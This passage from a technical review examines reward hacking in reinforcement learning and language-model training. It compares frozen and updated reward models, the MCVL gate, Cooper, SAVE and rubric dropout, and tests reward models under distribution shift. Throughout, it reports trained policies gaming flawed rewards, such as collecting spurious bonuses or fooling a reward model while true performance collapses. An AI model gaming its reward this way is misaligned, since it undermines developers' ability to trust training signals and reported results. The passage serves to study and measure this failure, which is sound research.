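| Frozen reward model | The policy, on fixed scores | How far the initial reward model can take the policy |
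| Updated reward model | The policy and the reward model | The combined effect of everything the updates bring |
| Continued offline training | The reward model, on a fixed dataset | Whether the reward model needed the policy's new outputs or just more training |
| Oracle run | The policy, on the true reward | The best result the learning algorithm can reach |

Suppose the final true scores are 20 for the ordinary learner, 40 for the frozen policy, 70 for the frozen reward model, 75 for the updated reward model and 80 for the oracle run. A study that ran only the ordinary learner and the updated reward model would report a gain of 55 points. The frozen reward model provides 50 of those points, so continued learning accounts for only 5. Training on the observed reward was also worse than no training, since the ordinary learner scored 20 points below the frozen policy.

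### A gate on new experience

Opryshko and colleagues use five of the six arms to test Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), leaving out continued offline training. MCVL works with agents that learn from a store of past transitions. Each transition records a situation, an action, the reward that followed and the next situation. The agent trains its own reward model on the observed rewards. It also trains a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given point. MCVL decides which new transitions may enter the store:

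1. Before the main task, the agent pretrains on transitions that contain no reward hacking. For small grid puzzles, these come from a safe version of the task without the loophole. For simulated robots, random movement is enough, because it almost never triggers the loophole.
2. When a new transition arrives, the program compares its reward with the reward model's prediction. If the two nearly agree, the transition enters the store without a check.
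3. If they disagree, the program makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps. Only one copy has the new transition in its training data.
4. Both copies act from the same starting situations. The agent's current reward model scores their behaviour, and the value function adds an estimate for whatever lies beyond the last step.
5. If the copy that learned from the transition scores at least as well as the other, the transition enters the store. Otherwise the program discards it and restarts the episode.

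In a puzzle called Box Moving, the agent should push a box upward, but a cell at the bottom gives a spurious bonus of 5. After the agent first collects the bonus, the copy that trains on that transition learns to push the box down to collect it again. The current reward model has not been trained on the bonus, so it gives this behaviour a low score and the gate rejects the transition. In a variant where the bonus is at the top and doesn't conflict with the goal, the gate accepts every transition.

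The gate has to look more than one training step ahead. When Opryshko and colleagues compared the policy before and after a single step, the check did not reliably prevent hacking. The policy changes only once the value function rates the new behaviour higher, and by then the reward model does too. Discarding every transition with a surprising reward did worse than the gate, because some surprising rewards are legitimate.

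MCVL comes with a guarantee. Suppose the scoring in step 4 is never more than ε away from the true return of either copy. Then the gate rejects every transition that would lower the true return by more than 2ε, and it never rejects one that would raise the true return by more than 2ε. The reason is that two errors of at most ε each can't reverse a difference larger than 2ε. If the copies act in an exact simulation, and enough rollouts average out any chance variation,

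ε ≤ ((1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ)) × (largest reward-model error) + γⁿ × (largest value-function error)

n is the number of steps scored, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With the default settings for the puzzles, γ = 0.95 and n = 30, the two multipliers are 15.7 and 0.21. If the reward model is off by 0.05 per step, ε can therefore reach 0.79, and the gate could admit a transition that lowers true return by 1.57 even with a perfect value function. Opryshko and colleagues expect the real margin to be smaller, because the same reward model scores both copies and many of its errors cancel.

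The guarantee has three limits. It measures errors against the intended reward, which is unknown in most real tasks. If the reward model already values the wrong behaviour, ε is large and the guarantee is weak. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect boosts repeatedly instead of following the course. The guarantee also covers one decision at a time, so small losses could add up over many admitted transitions. And it doesn't cover transitions that skip the check in step 2.

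### The frozen reward model in seven tasks

Opryshko and colleagues ran each arm with ten random seeds on four grid puzzles and three simulated robot tasks. In every task the observed reward has a deliberate flaw, and a program measures true performance separately. The ordinary learners exploited the flaws, while MCVL finished close to the oracle run in all seven tasks. The frozen policy fell well short in the three robot tasks, so further learning was worthwhile there.

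In the frozen-reward-model arm, the policy trains on the scores of the pretrained reward model, and no gate filters its experience:

| Task | Flaw in the observed reward | True performance with a frozen reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | A cell at the bottom pays a bonus | Matched the oracle run |
| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch makes worthless rocks pay more than diamonds | Matched the oracle run |
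| Reacher (robot arm) | Holding the arm in a hidden spot pays 50 | Matched the oracle run |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | Hitting the ground hard at speed pays a bonus | Matched the oracle run on average |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | Running with the front tip low pays a bonus | Matched the oracle run |
| Absent Supervisor | A forbidden shortcut costs nothing when no supervisor is present | Collapsed |
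| Tomato Watering | A bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato | Fell, but the comparison with MCVL isn't fair |

Without the frozen reward model as a comparison, MCVL would appear to have solved seven tasks, but the comparison shows that five of them don't need the gate. The pretraining data contained none of the bonuses in those five tasks, so the reward model gave them no special value, and because it was frozen, it never learned to.

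The frozen reward model failed on the Absent Supervisor task. The supervisor is always present during pretraining but only half the time in the full task, so the reward model had to extrapolate the reward for taking the shortcut when the supervisor is absent. Nine of the ten frozen-reward runs did worse than the worst oracle run. Their observed return also stayed low, so these policies were following errors in the frozen reward model rather than exploiting the flaw in the observed reward.

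In Tomato Watering, the observed return was far above anything truly achievable while true performance fell, which is the usual sign of reward hacking. But the gate in that task scores its copies with a simulation that tracks which tomatoes are really wet. The frozen-reward arm has no gate, so it never uses that simulation. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the two arms can't be attributed to the gate alone.

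In one of the ten frozen-reward runs in Ant, the policy exploited errors in the reward model, which drove its predicted return far above any achievable true return while its true performance collapsed. The average stayed close to the oracle's because of the other nine runs. A study with three seeds would miss a failure this rare 73% of the time. Freezing did only slightly worse than the gate when counting all runs that ended below the worst oracle run, with three such runs against two in Ant and three against one in HalfCheetah.

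### What the frozen arm leaves open

Opryshko and colleagues describe the frozen-reward-model arm as isolating the gate's contribution, but besides having no gate, that arm has a reward model that stops learning and a policy that trains on the model's predictions. MCVL instead trains its policy on the observed rewards of the transitions it admits, so it keeps receiving new information about rewards after pretraining, unlike the frozen-reward arm. Either the gate or this information could explain the result in Absent Supervisor.

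An arm with a live reward model and no gate would help separate these effects. Opryshko and colleagues argue that this reward model would learn the bonus and behave like the ordinary learner. That is plausible for their tasks, where the observed reward is wrong, but they did not run this arm. An arm with a gate and a frozen reward model would complete the design.

The arms also used different amounts of computation. With the default puzzle settings, one check takes 10,000 training updates and 1,200 simulated steps. On the robot tasks, MCVL took between 1.8 and 4.2 times as long as the ordinary learner, and a HalfCheetah run took 272 minutes instead of 65. Training the frozen arm for the same time wouldn't necessarily be fairer, since longer training on a flawed score can do more harm.

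Two further tests changed the environment after pretraining. One replaced the single supervisor in Absent Supervisor with ten, a purely visual change, and the gate caught hacking less consistently because the reward model's predictions drifted far from the correct values. The other removed two walls to open a route around the forbidden cell. The agent learned a better policy, but its gate again became less reliable. The gate therefore depends on how well the reward model generalizes to unfamiliar situations. Poor generalization also ruined the frozen-reward runs in Absent Supervisor.

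Opryshko and colleagues also asked whether a penalty for moving away from the frozen policy, like the one in *Correlated Proxies*, could have replaced the gate. Without training with the penalty, they computed, for each seed of the grid puzzles, whether any penalty strength would rank the oracle policy above both the frozen policy and the hacking policy. With one method of making the policies random, such a strength existed in all ten seeds of Absent Supervisor and in none of the other puzzles. With another, it existed in at most six seeds of any puzzle and never in Rocks and Diamonds. Freezing the reward model worked in Rocks and Diamonds but failed in Absent Supervisor, so neither safeguard can replace the other across these tasks.

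### Language models whose reward model receives verified answers

Mathematics problems are convenient for testing updated reward models with language models because their answers are known. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained two small language models on 10,000 such problems. Their reward model takes the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and scores whether the response is correct. It judged 89.4% of responses correctly on a separate benchmark.

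The Cooper paper compares three rewards: a rule-based checker that extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference, the reward model kept frozen, and Cooper, which updates the reward model at every step. In Cooper, the policy writes 16 responses to each problem. The checker finds a correct one, and a copy of the initial language model rewrites it to reach a wrong answer. The reward model then learns to score the correct version higher. The checker is suitable for picking the correct response because 96% of the responses it accepts are correct, even though it accepts only 63% of the correct ones.

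Accuracy averaged over five mathematics tests was:

| Training reward | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Updated reward model (Cooper) | 58.0% | 42.7% |

These are unweighted averages of the published test scores. For the frozen reward model with Qwen2.5, the paper reports an average of 38.91%, which doesn't match the average of its five scores.

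Hong and colleagues conclude that updating the reward model during training, as Cooper does, prevents reward hacking. With a frozen reward model, training reward jumped to nearly 1.0 around step 120, and accuracy on the MATH500 test fell from 58% to below 52%. The run with the updated reward model finished at 58%, so a developer who watched test accuracy could have stopped the frozen run before the fall and obtained almost the same score. The comparison shows that Cooper can train for longer without collapsing, but it is weaker evidence about which method gives the better policy at its best.

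The updates also gave the reward model information that the frozen one never had, because they included answers verified by the checker at every step. Training with the checker alone produced policies that scored within about half a point of Cooper's. That difference is weak evidence that Cooper improves on the checker, since the results table has one score per arm and no measure of how much scores vary between training runs. The checker's labels may have kept the reward model's judgments close to the checker's, which would fit these results. To test whether the timing of the updates mattered, Hong and colleagues would have needed another arm, in which a reward model learns from all the same pairs and is then frozen while a new policy trains.

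The reward models' benchmark accuracy would not have predicted the difference between the arms. The updated reward model stayed at about 89.7% throughout training and the frozen one scored 89.4%, but Qwen2.5 trained with the frozen one reached roughly half the accuracy it reached with Cooper.

In *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a frozen reward model did not collapse. The policies operated computers, played text-based games and wrote code. The reward for each step was +1 or −1 for the outcome of the whole attempt, plus the reward model's average verdict on that step, which lies between −1 and 1. A step in a failed attempt therefore can't score higher than a step in a successful one, even if the policy fools the reward model. This probably explains why there was no collapse, though the study did not include a run without the outcome reward.

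| Success rate | Before training | Frozen reward model | Updated reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, familiar kinds of task | 40.4% | 48.3% | 49.6% |
| Computer use, new kinds of task | 16.1% | 19.8% | 20.0% |
| Text games, familiar kinds of task | 39.0% | 51.1% | 55.6% |
| Text games, new kinds of task | 44.9% | 59.3% | 61.8% |
| Coding (LiveBench) | 31.3% | 38.8% | 40.0% |

Most of the improvement came without any updates to the reward model. Updating it added 1.3 points on familiar computer tasks, or three tasks out of 230, and 0.2 points on new ones, or less than one task out of 139. The gain from updating was larger in the text games. For coding, the reward model writes tests for the policy's programs, and joint training raised the share of accurate tests on LiveBench from 27.8% to 73.3%. The policy's success rate rose by only 1.2 points, so greatly improving the reward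 model made little difference to the policy when a reliable outcome signal was already available.

### Updating without any new labels

Checkers and task outcomes provide information from outside the reward model. In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to improve a reward model without outside information. In their method, SAVE, the reward model learns to predict the average score that the policy's responses will get on each prompt. The method treats responses that score above this predicted average as good and those below it as bad, and ignores those too close to it. Training then pushes the scores of the two groups apart.

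They measured the reward model's average accuracy on six sets of held-out comparisons, with two different policies supplying the responses:

| Version of the reward model | Qwen2.5 policy, 3 billion parameters | Qwen3 policy, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward model | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| Continued offline training on labelled comparisons | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Updates on the highest and lowest scorer in each group | 76.0 | 76.1 |
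| Updates with the group's average score as the anchor | 69.0 | 68.6 |
| SAVE with a frozen policy | 76.4 | 76.5 |
| SAVE with a learning policy | 76.7 | 77.3 |

Updating a reward model can be worse than freezing it, as one of the simple methods scored about seven points lower. The method that pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest gave no benefit on average, and Wang, Wu and colleagues show why with a prompt that asks for the topic of a passage about early colour film. The policy answered "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", which are both correct and scored 7.47 and 7.72. The pairing method would teach the reward model that the second answer is better. SAVE counted both as good because they scored above its anchor for this prompt, 5.38.

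The frozen-policy arm measures what the policy's own learning adds, which is 0.3 points with the Qwen2.5 policy and 0.8 with the Qwen3 policy. Changing the learning rates, the number of responses per prompt or the size of the ignored zone moved the Qwen2.5 result between 76.4 and 76.7, and the main result uses the best setting from each of these tests. The 0.3-point gain is therefore no larger than the effect of tuning. With the Qwen3 policy, about two thirds of the gain comes from a single benchmark, on which SAVE scored 71.4 with a learning policy and 68.3 with a frozen one. Whether a learning policy supplies better training data than a frozen one is still unresolved.

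Wang, Wu and colleagues also prove that policy training steers responses toward those that expose the reward model's weaknesses. The proof assumes that optimization increases the reward model's errors on the policy's outputs, so it applies when overoptimization is already under way. Even then, exposing an error doesn't correct it, and SAVE has no outside signal to correct it with. If a reward model overrates lists, for example, responses with lists will tend to land above the anchor, and the update will tend to push their scores higher.

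They then measured how well the reward models trained policies. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, compared the policies' answers with those of a stronger model, GPT-5.2, on a set of prompts called AlpacaEval 2. The win rates below include a correction for the judge's preference for long answers:

| Training | Qwen2.5 policy | Qwen3 policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 15.4% | 50.0% |
| Frozen initial reward model | 16.3% | 51.7% |
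| SAVE, with policy and reward model learning together | 17.9% | 53.3% |
| New policy on the frozen SAVE reward model | 20.2% | 54.2% |

The best policies were trained on a frozen reward model that had already been improved. SAVE's advantage therefore doesn't require the reward model to keep changing while the policy learns. However, the table leaves out the last arm's longer training time. The Qwen3 policy took 26 hours to train on the initial reward model and 29 hours with SAVE, while producing the improved reward model and then training a new policy on it would take about 55 hours. The length correction also matters, because without it the Qwen2.5 policy won 24.4% of comparisons after training on the frozen initial reward model and 21.6% after training with SAVE.

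An updated reward can also stop distinguishing between responses. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, trained a single language model in alternating phases of fixed length, one for writing responses and one for writing the rubrics that a fixed judge used to score them. At checkpoints up to step 800, 27% to 32% of prompts provided no training signal because all their sampled responses got the same score. At step 1,000, the share was 44%. Average performance on five tests was 60.8 at step 500 and 61.0 at step 1,000.

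Chen and colleagues replaced the fixed schedule with one that switches to writing rubrics when the scores stop separating responses, and report better results than the best fixed schedule on all eight of their tasks. But the new rubrics earn reward for widening the gap that the old rubric found between two responses, and lose reward for reversing it. Like SAVE, this procedure can sharpen an existing judgement but cannot detect that the judgement was wrong.

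### Equal labels from old and new policies

A fairer comparison gives every arm the same number of outside labels. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, did this with a 9-billion-parameter language model and up to 200,000 simulated choices between pairs of responses. The simulated judge was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. They compared four procedures:

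- Offline: the starting policy writes all the responses, the reward model learns from the judge's choices, and the policy then trains on the frozen result.
- Periodic: after every 25,600 choices, the latest policy writes new responses. A new reward model learns from all the choices so far, and a reset policy trains on it.
- Online: after every 64 choices, the reward model and the policy both change slightly.
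- Information-directed: this procedure works like the online one, but 100 small additional networks also estimate the reward. The judge sees the pair of responses on which they disagree most.

The final score was the policy's win rate against the starting policy on 1,000 new prompts. The information-directed procedure needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the offline procedure with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also project that the information-directed procedure with a million choices would match the offline procedure with a billion. That projection relies on a fitted curve under which every procedure eventually wins 100% of comparisons, and it extends the offline results to 5,000 times as many choices as they collected.

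Earlier online methods improved at first and then collapsed, even though their reward models kept learning. Saving an earlier version of the policy or lowering the learning rate helped but reduced performance. Asghari and colleagues avoided the collapse by changing the policy's update. If the reward model gives a response probability p of winning, that response gets a training signal of p − 0.5 and the other response in the pair gets 0.5 − p. They then add a small positive constant to both signals. If p is 0.7 and the constant is 0.05, for example, the signals change from 0.20 and −0.20 to 0.25 and −0.15.

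When a policy collapses in a frozen arm, the cause may be its update rule rather than the frozen reward model, and the same failure might appear with an updated reward model. Attributing the collapse to freezing requires running the updated arm with the same rule and finding that it does not collapse. Cooper meets this condition, since its frozen and updated arms used the same algorithm.

Asghari and colleagues compared the online and offline procedures using the same number of labels, but the procedures also differ in other ways. For every 64 choices, the online procedure samples 2,048 responses and trains the policy on 512 ordered pairs. The offline procedure, as they describe it, samples about 256 responses and trains on 128 pairs. The online procedure also trains on the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest, and its update includes the added constant. These differences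 might account for part of the gain that appears to come from the labels.

The periodic arm, like the offline arm, trains each policy on a frozen reward model, but it did much better. This suggests that labels on newer policies' responses are valuable even without continuous updates. However, periodic training takes a lot of compute because each round starts again from the original policy and reward model.

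The offline arm also had an advantage because it saved the policy every 160 batches and kept the version with the highest win rate on a separate test set. A decline after the peak therefore could not lower its result, as it could for the frozen arm in Cooper. With 200,000 choices, there are about 20 saved versions to compare on 1,000 prompts each. Human judges would have had to make about 20,000 more judgements to compare them, roughly as many as the information-directed arm used in total to match the offline arm.

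The simulated judge supplied both the training labels and the final scores, as in other gold-reward experiments. But the online arms get its labels on their own latest responses, so they have more opportunity to learn its quirks. The gap might be smaller if a different judge gave the final scores.

### Scoring a reward model that changes

The proxy reward from an updated reward model can't be used to track the policy's progress, because the scale changes along with the policy. If the average score is 0.5 at both step 100 and step 500, the policy may have improved while the reward model became stricter, or neither may have changed. In Cooper, the training reward stayed near 0.5 with the updated reward model and rose to nearly 1.0 with the frozen one, and only the accuracy tests showed which policy was better.

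Comparing the arms requires a fixed external measure, applied to saved responses from the same points in each run. Rescoring all responses with a copy of the initial reward model would put the scores on the same scale, but it would favour the frozen arm, which was trained against that model. The last version of the updated reward model has the opposite problem, because it was trained on the updated arm's responses and possibly never on the frozen arm's.

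Hong et al. and Wang, Xie et al. could use known answers and task success. For open-ended prompts, Wang, Wu et al. used a language-model judge that had no part in training their reward model, and they say human preference studies would be stronger evidence.

### A minimal set of arms

A developer who wants to show that updating a reward model improves the policy needs at least these five arms:

| Arm | Set-up | What a result would mean |
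|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | No further training | Any arm that ends below it did harm |
| Frozen reward model | The policy trains on the initial reward model, and the developer saves it at regular intervals | The best saved version shows what freezing and early stopping achieve, and the last shows how far the policy declines |
| Updated reward model | The policy and the reward model learn together | The method under test |
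| Refitted reward model | The initial reward model learns from every label in the updated run, then stays frozen while a new policy trains on it | The value of the labels without the continuous updates |
| Reference run | The policy trains on the true reward, or on a reliable checker if one exists | Whether the learning algorithm works when the reward is good |

If the updated arm beats the frozen arm's last version but not its best, early stopping would have been enough, as may have happened on MATH500. If the updated and refitted arms tie, the labels explain the gain, and the developer can update in a few large rounds instead of at every step. If the updated arm beats the refitted arm, the timing of the labels matters, perhaps because they arrive while the policy is still exploiting an error. If the frozen arm matches the reference run, as in five of the seven MCVL tasks, the task is too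 easy to show a benefit from updating.

All the arms should start from the same policy and receive the same tuning effort. The frozen and updated arms should sample the same number of responses, or the developer should report how the numbers differ. The developer should choose the best saved version on one set of prompts and report its quality on another, as in the offline arm of Asghari and colleagues. The developer should also report results for individual seeds alongside the averages, because the average in Ant hid a run that had collapsed.

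The starting policy needs no training run, and open-ended tasks usually have no true reward or checker for a reference run, which leaves three training runs per seed. If the budget covers only two, the refitted arm is the one to postpone, but without it the developer can't tell whether any gain came from the updates or the labels.

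## Testing reward models and policies under distribution shift

Any arm in these comparisons can do well on the tasks it trained on and badly elsewhere. Later prompts, users and environments will differ from those in the experiment, and the reward model, the policy or both may not carry over. The causes vary, and each calls for its own test:

| What changes | Example | Test that covers it |
|---|---|---|
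| The policy's own outputs, because it learns | A response that was rare at the start becomes common | Judge outputs from saved versions of the policy at several levels of optimization |
| Wording | The same answer appears in other words or in French | Rewrite the responses in a test set and keep the labels |
| Subject | A reward model trained on chat has to score computer code | Test on comparisons from the other subject |
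| Whose preferences count | Other raters follow other guidelines | Test on comparisons that those raters made |
| Start states | A robot begins in a room it rarely visited | Train a new policy from there on the frozen reward |
| Dynamics, meaning how the environment responds to actions | A wall moves or a leg stops working | Train a new policy on the frozen reward in the changed environment |
| Observations | The score display disappears from a game | Edit the images, compare the reward model's outputs, then train a policy |

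Training can shift a policy's outputs toward ones the reward model overrates, even when the prompts, raters and environment stay the same. The other shifts come from outside the policy and would occur even if it never trained. The two kinds therefore need separate tests, such as translated comparisons for a shift to French and an optimized policy's outputs for the shift that training causes.

### Rewording the responses or changing the subject

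Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, measured how shifts in wording and subject affect different kinds of reward model. An explicit reward model is the usual kind, a language model with an extra output that produces the score. An implicit reward model has no extra output. Its score for a response is

β × ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

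where β is a fixed constant. A response scores well if training has made the model more likely to write it. Both kinds can start from the same language model and learn from the same comparisons with the same Bradley–Terry objective, so a difference in accuracy comes from how they compute the score. The researchers also tested explicit generative reward models, which ask the language model whether a response is good and use the probability of "Yes" as the score.

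They trained all three kinds from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In a chat experiment, the training data were 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a general dataset whose labels come from GPT-4's ratings. To shift the wording, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French or Spanish. To shift the subject, the researchers used comparisons about mathematics and code. In a second experiment, the reward models learned from 1,000 comparisons about mathematics, so chat and code became the new subjects. Average accuracy was:

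| Training data | Test | Explicit | Explicit generative | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same kind of data | 0.752 | 0.714 | 0.646 |
| Chat | New wording | 0.665 | 0.666 | 0.602 |
| Chat | New subject | 0.621 | 0.616 | 0.720 |
| Mathematics | Same kind of data | 0.971 | 0.979 | 0.972 |
| Mathematics | New wording | 0.988 | 0.918 | 0.515 |
| Mathematics | New subject | 0.505 | 0.563 | 0.517 |

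In the mathematics experiment, all three kinds of reward model score about 0.97 on a conventional held-out test, so the test can't distinguish them. With new wording, the implicit models fall almost to chance while the explicit ones barely drop. With a new subject, all three are close to chance. In the chat experiment, by contrast, the implicit models are about ten points more accurate than the explicit ones on new subjects. Calling a reward model robust therefore makes little sense without naming the shift.

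Four of the five test sets behind the new-subject averages for mathematics are versions of the same 200 UltraFeedback comparisons (the originals, the paraphrases and the two translations). The implicit models scored between 0.433 and 0.475 on these four and 0.740 on code, so their average of 0.517 does not represent either result. The "new wording" test in that experiment also isolates the effect of wording less well than the paraphrases do, because it uses mathematics problems from a different benchmark, which may differ in more than wording.

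A smaller experiment shows why rewording hurts implicit reward models. The prompts asked whether a language model agrees with a statement. The preferred replies agreed, as in "In my view, the answer is yes", and the rejected ones disagreed, as in "My judgement: no". Both explicit and implicit models ranked these replies perfectly, even for statements they had not seen. Razin and colleagues then changed the replies to phrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit models still ranked the replies perfectly, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. An implicit model learns by changing the probabilities of particular words. Raising the probability of "yes" lowers the probability of other words that fit the same place, including "certainly", and lowering the probability of "no" raises that of "nope".

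A rewritten test set is useful only if its labels are still correct. The researchers read 40 of the UltraFeedback paraphrases and found 39 valid. The invalid one was for a prompt with a single correct answer, such as the name of a country, which can't be reworded without becoming wrong. GPT-5 mini then checked all 400 paraphrases and flagged nine as possibly invalid. An error rate of about 2% is too small to explain the explicit models' drop in accuracy from 0.752 to 0.687 on the paraphrases alone.

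### Changing whose preferences count

Two groups of raters can prefer different answers from the same pair, so a reward model trained on one group's preferences may misjudge another's. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others without further training. Their datasets include three on helpfulness and three on harmlessness.

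Their subject is weak-to-strong training, in which a small model supplies the labels for a larger one. The small model, called the weak teacher, learns from half of a dataset with its original labels. It then labels the other half, and the larger model, called the student, learns from those labels. The question is whether the student becomes better than its teacher, and whether any improvement holds on other datasets. Le and colleagues measure this with three quantities:

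- **Raw gain** is the student's accuracy minus the teacher's on the dataset they trained on (the source).
- **Out-of-distribution gain** is the same difference on a dataset that neither trained on (the target).
- **Net transfer score** is the out-of-distribution gain minus any accuracy that the student lost on the source relative to its teacher. If the student lost nothing there, the subtraction is zero.

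The table shows accuracies for a student with 8 billion parameters and a teacher with 1 billion. The source is HelpSteer3, in which several human annotators graded each comparison, and the target is the helpfulness half of Anthropic's HH-RLHF:

| Reward model | Accuracy on source | Accuracy on target | Raw gain | Out-of-distribution gain | Net transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 74.03 | 52.96 | | | |
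| Student, plain training | 75.74 | 54.42 | 1.71 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Student, SEAM | 58.36 | 62.91 | −15.67 | 9.95 | −5.72 |
| Student, ANCHOR | 77.60 | 61.15 | 3.57 | 8.19 | 8.19 |

In SEAM, the larger model writes explanations that help the teacher choose its labels. The SEAM student beats its teacher by 9.95 points on the target (62.91 − 52.96) but loses 15.67 points on the source (74.03 − 58.36), for a net transfer score of −5.72. Le and colleagues' method, ANCHOR, adds a penalty that keeps the student's internal representations close to those of its starting model, and it improves on both datasets here.

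The net transfer score is a reasonable summary for a developer who needs the reward model to work both in distribution and on the target. For use only on the target, the SEAM student is the better choice because it has the highest accuracy there. The score is relative to the teacher, which is barely better than chance on the target, so a reward model can show a large out-of-distribution gain and still be poor. Reports should therefore give the accuracies alongside the gains.

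A student can fail on a target because its labels were weak or because the source dataset teaches something that doesn't transfer. Le and colleagues separate the two causes with further reference models, which are as large as the student but trained on original labels:

| Model with 8 billion parameters | Accuracy on the HH-RLHF target |
|---|---|
| Trained on the target's own labels | 72.64 |
| Trained on the source's original labels | 60.98 |
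| Trained on the source with the teacher's labels (plain training) | 54.42 |

The student scores 18.22 points below a model trained on the target. The shift accounts for 11.66 of these points, which remain even with the source's original labels, and weak supervision accounts for the other 6.56. Averaged over all the out-of-distribution tests, the shift lowers scores by 5.22 points, and weak supervision lowers them by a further 1.15 with plain training and 0.23 with ANCHOR. Better training on the source can therefore recover only a small part of the average drop.

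These tests don't isolate the effect of preferences, because the datasets differ in other ways. HelpSteer3's prompts average 565 tokens and its preferred responses 389, against 162 and 56 in the HH-RLHF helpfulness data. The responses also came from different sources, and annotators compared them differently. Le and colleagues call this a compound shift and don't claim to know which part causes the harm. To isolate preferences, one would have to give the same pairs of responses to two groups of raters and train on one group's choices.

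ANCHOR doesn't solve the problem either. With another family of models, its student improved on HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback but fell 2.61 points below its teacher on HH-RLHF. Transfer to one new dataset is thus weak evidence of transfer to another. Le and colleagues did not train policies with any of these reward models. Their closest test was best-of-4 selection on UltraFeedback, where ANCHOR picked the best response 2.22 points more often than plain training.

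### Changing the environment

In games and robotics, a learned reward can be correct for everything that happens in one environment and wrong in another. Suppose an agent stands between two doors and should go through the right-hand one. One learned reward gives 1 for arriving on the right, and another gives 1 for pressing the button marked "right". Both score every possible action correctly, so no test in this environment alone can distinguish them. If someone swaps the wiring of the buttons, a new policy trained on the first reward finds the correct door, while one trained on the second goes through the wrong door every time.

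*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu et al.) tests whether learned rewards transfer when the dynamics change. In one test, a barrier in a maze moved, so the agent had to go around the other side. In the other, two legs of a simulated four-legged robot were disabled, so it needed a new gait. The learned reward transferred when it depended only on the agent's state and not on its actions.

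Leaving out actions doesn't protect against changes in what the environment contains. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, studied a grid in which the goal block appears in the top left or bottom right corner, depending on a coin flip. The agent earns 1 when it covers the block and 0 otherwise. They trained a reward model directly on the true reward, using images of an expert's moves, which is easier than learning from human comparisons. The model's outputs closely matched the true reward in that environment.

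They then computed how much a small change in each pixel would change the reward model's output. A correct rule needs two images, one from before the move to locate the goal and one from after it to see whether the agent is there. The model's output depended almost entirely on the second image. They guessed that the model had learned to give 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 if none is. In training, both rules give the same output because the goal disappears from view only when the agent covers it. They confirmed the guess with handmade images. With the goal block removed from the grid, the model gave nearly 1 although the agent had not reached a goal. With a second goal block added, it gave nearly 0 even when the agent reached one of them.

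Michaud and colleagues trained new policies in a grid with goals in both corners, and those trained on the faulty reward earned almost the same true return as those trained on the true reward. The faulty reward gave wrong outputs, about 0 on a goal and slightly below 0 elsewhere. Reaching a goal still earned more than staying away, and a policy needs only that difference. The researchers also describe, but did not test, an environment with an object that deletes every goal block when the agent touches it. The learned reward would send the agent to that object, for a true return of zero.

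Their Atari experiments support the same conclusion. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the reward model depended mostly on the score display, which changes as soon as a point is earned. In Breakout it depended on the ball, because the display there updates one step later. Removing the display made the Seaquest model's outputs much noisier but did not change the Breakout model's outputs. Yet a policy trained on the noisy Seaquest outputs did not collapse when measured by the true reward. Checking a reward model's outputs can therefore reveal hidden dependencies with little compute, but it can also flag harmless ones, and only training a policy shows whether a dependency does harm.

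Changes to a training environment can also weaken a safeguard, as the added supervisors and removed walls did for MCVL's gate.

### A medical policy on new medical prompts

The shifts above test reward models. A trained policy is also given new prompts, after optimization has already changed its outputs. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured both effects together. Their proxy uses rubrics instead of a trained reward model. Each training prompt has a rubric, which is a weighted list of criteria, and GPT-4o mini judges which criteria a response meets. The proxy reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Like a frozen reward model, the judge and the rubrics stay fixed while the policy trains.

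In the medical experiment, policies trained on prompts from RubricHub-Medical and answered 1,000 prompts from HealthBench-Hard, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. In the science experiment, they trained on RubricHub-Science and answered 368 ResearchQA prompts that were not in the training data. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another company, graded the same answers to the new prompts. Yang and colleagues call Sonnet's verdicts the gold score. They did not use Sonnet to provide the training reward because it costs 20 times as much per word as the training judge.

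For the medical policy with 8 billion parameters, the gold score and the training judge's score both rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same answers climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. In the science experiment, the gold score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600. On the training prompts, the policies averaged 98.0% and 94.8% of the available reward late in the run, so the training reward did not reveal the decline.

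The remedy that Yang and colleagues propose, Rubric Dropout, leaves out a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All 16 responses to a prompt face the same reduced rubric, so their scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as a tidy summary that earns credit for good organization, then pays only part of the time. The next table gives gold scores on the new prompts, with late scores averaged over steps 400 to 600:

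| Experiment | Policy size | Peak without dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropout | Late, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
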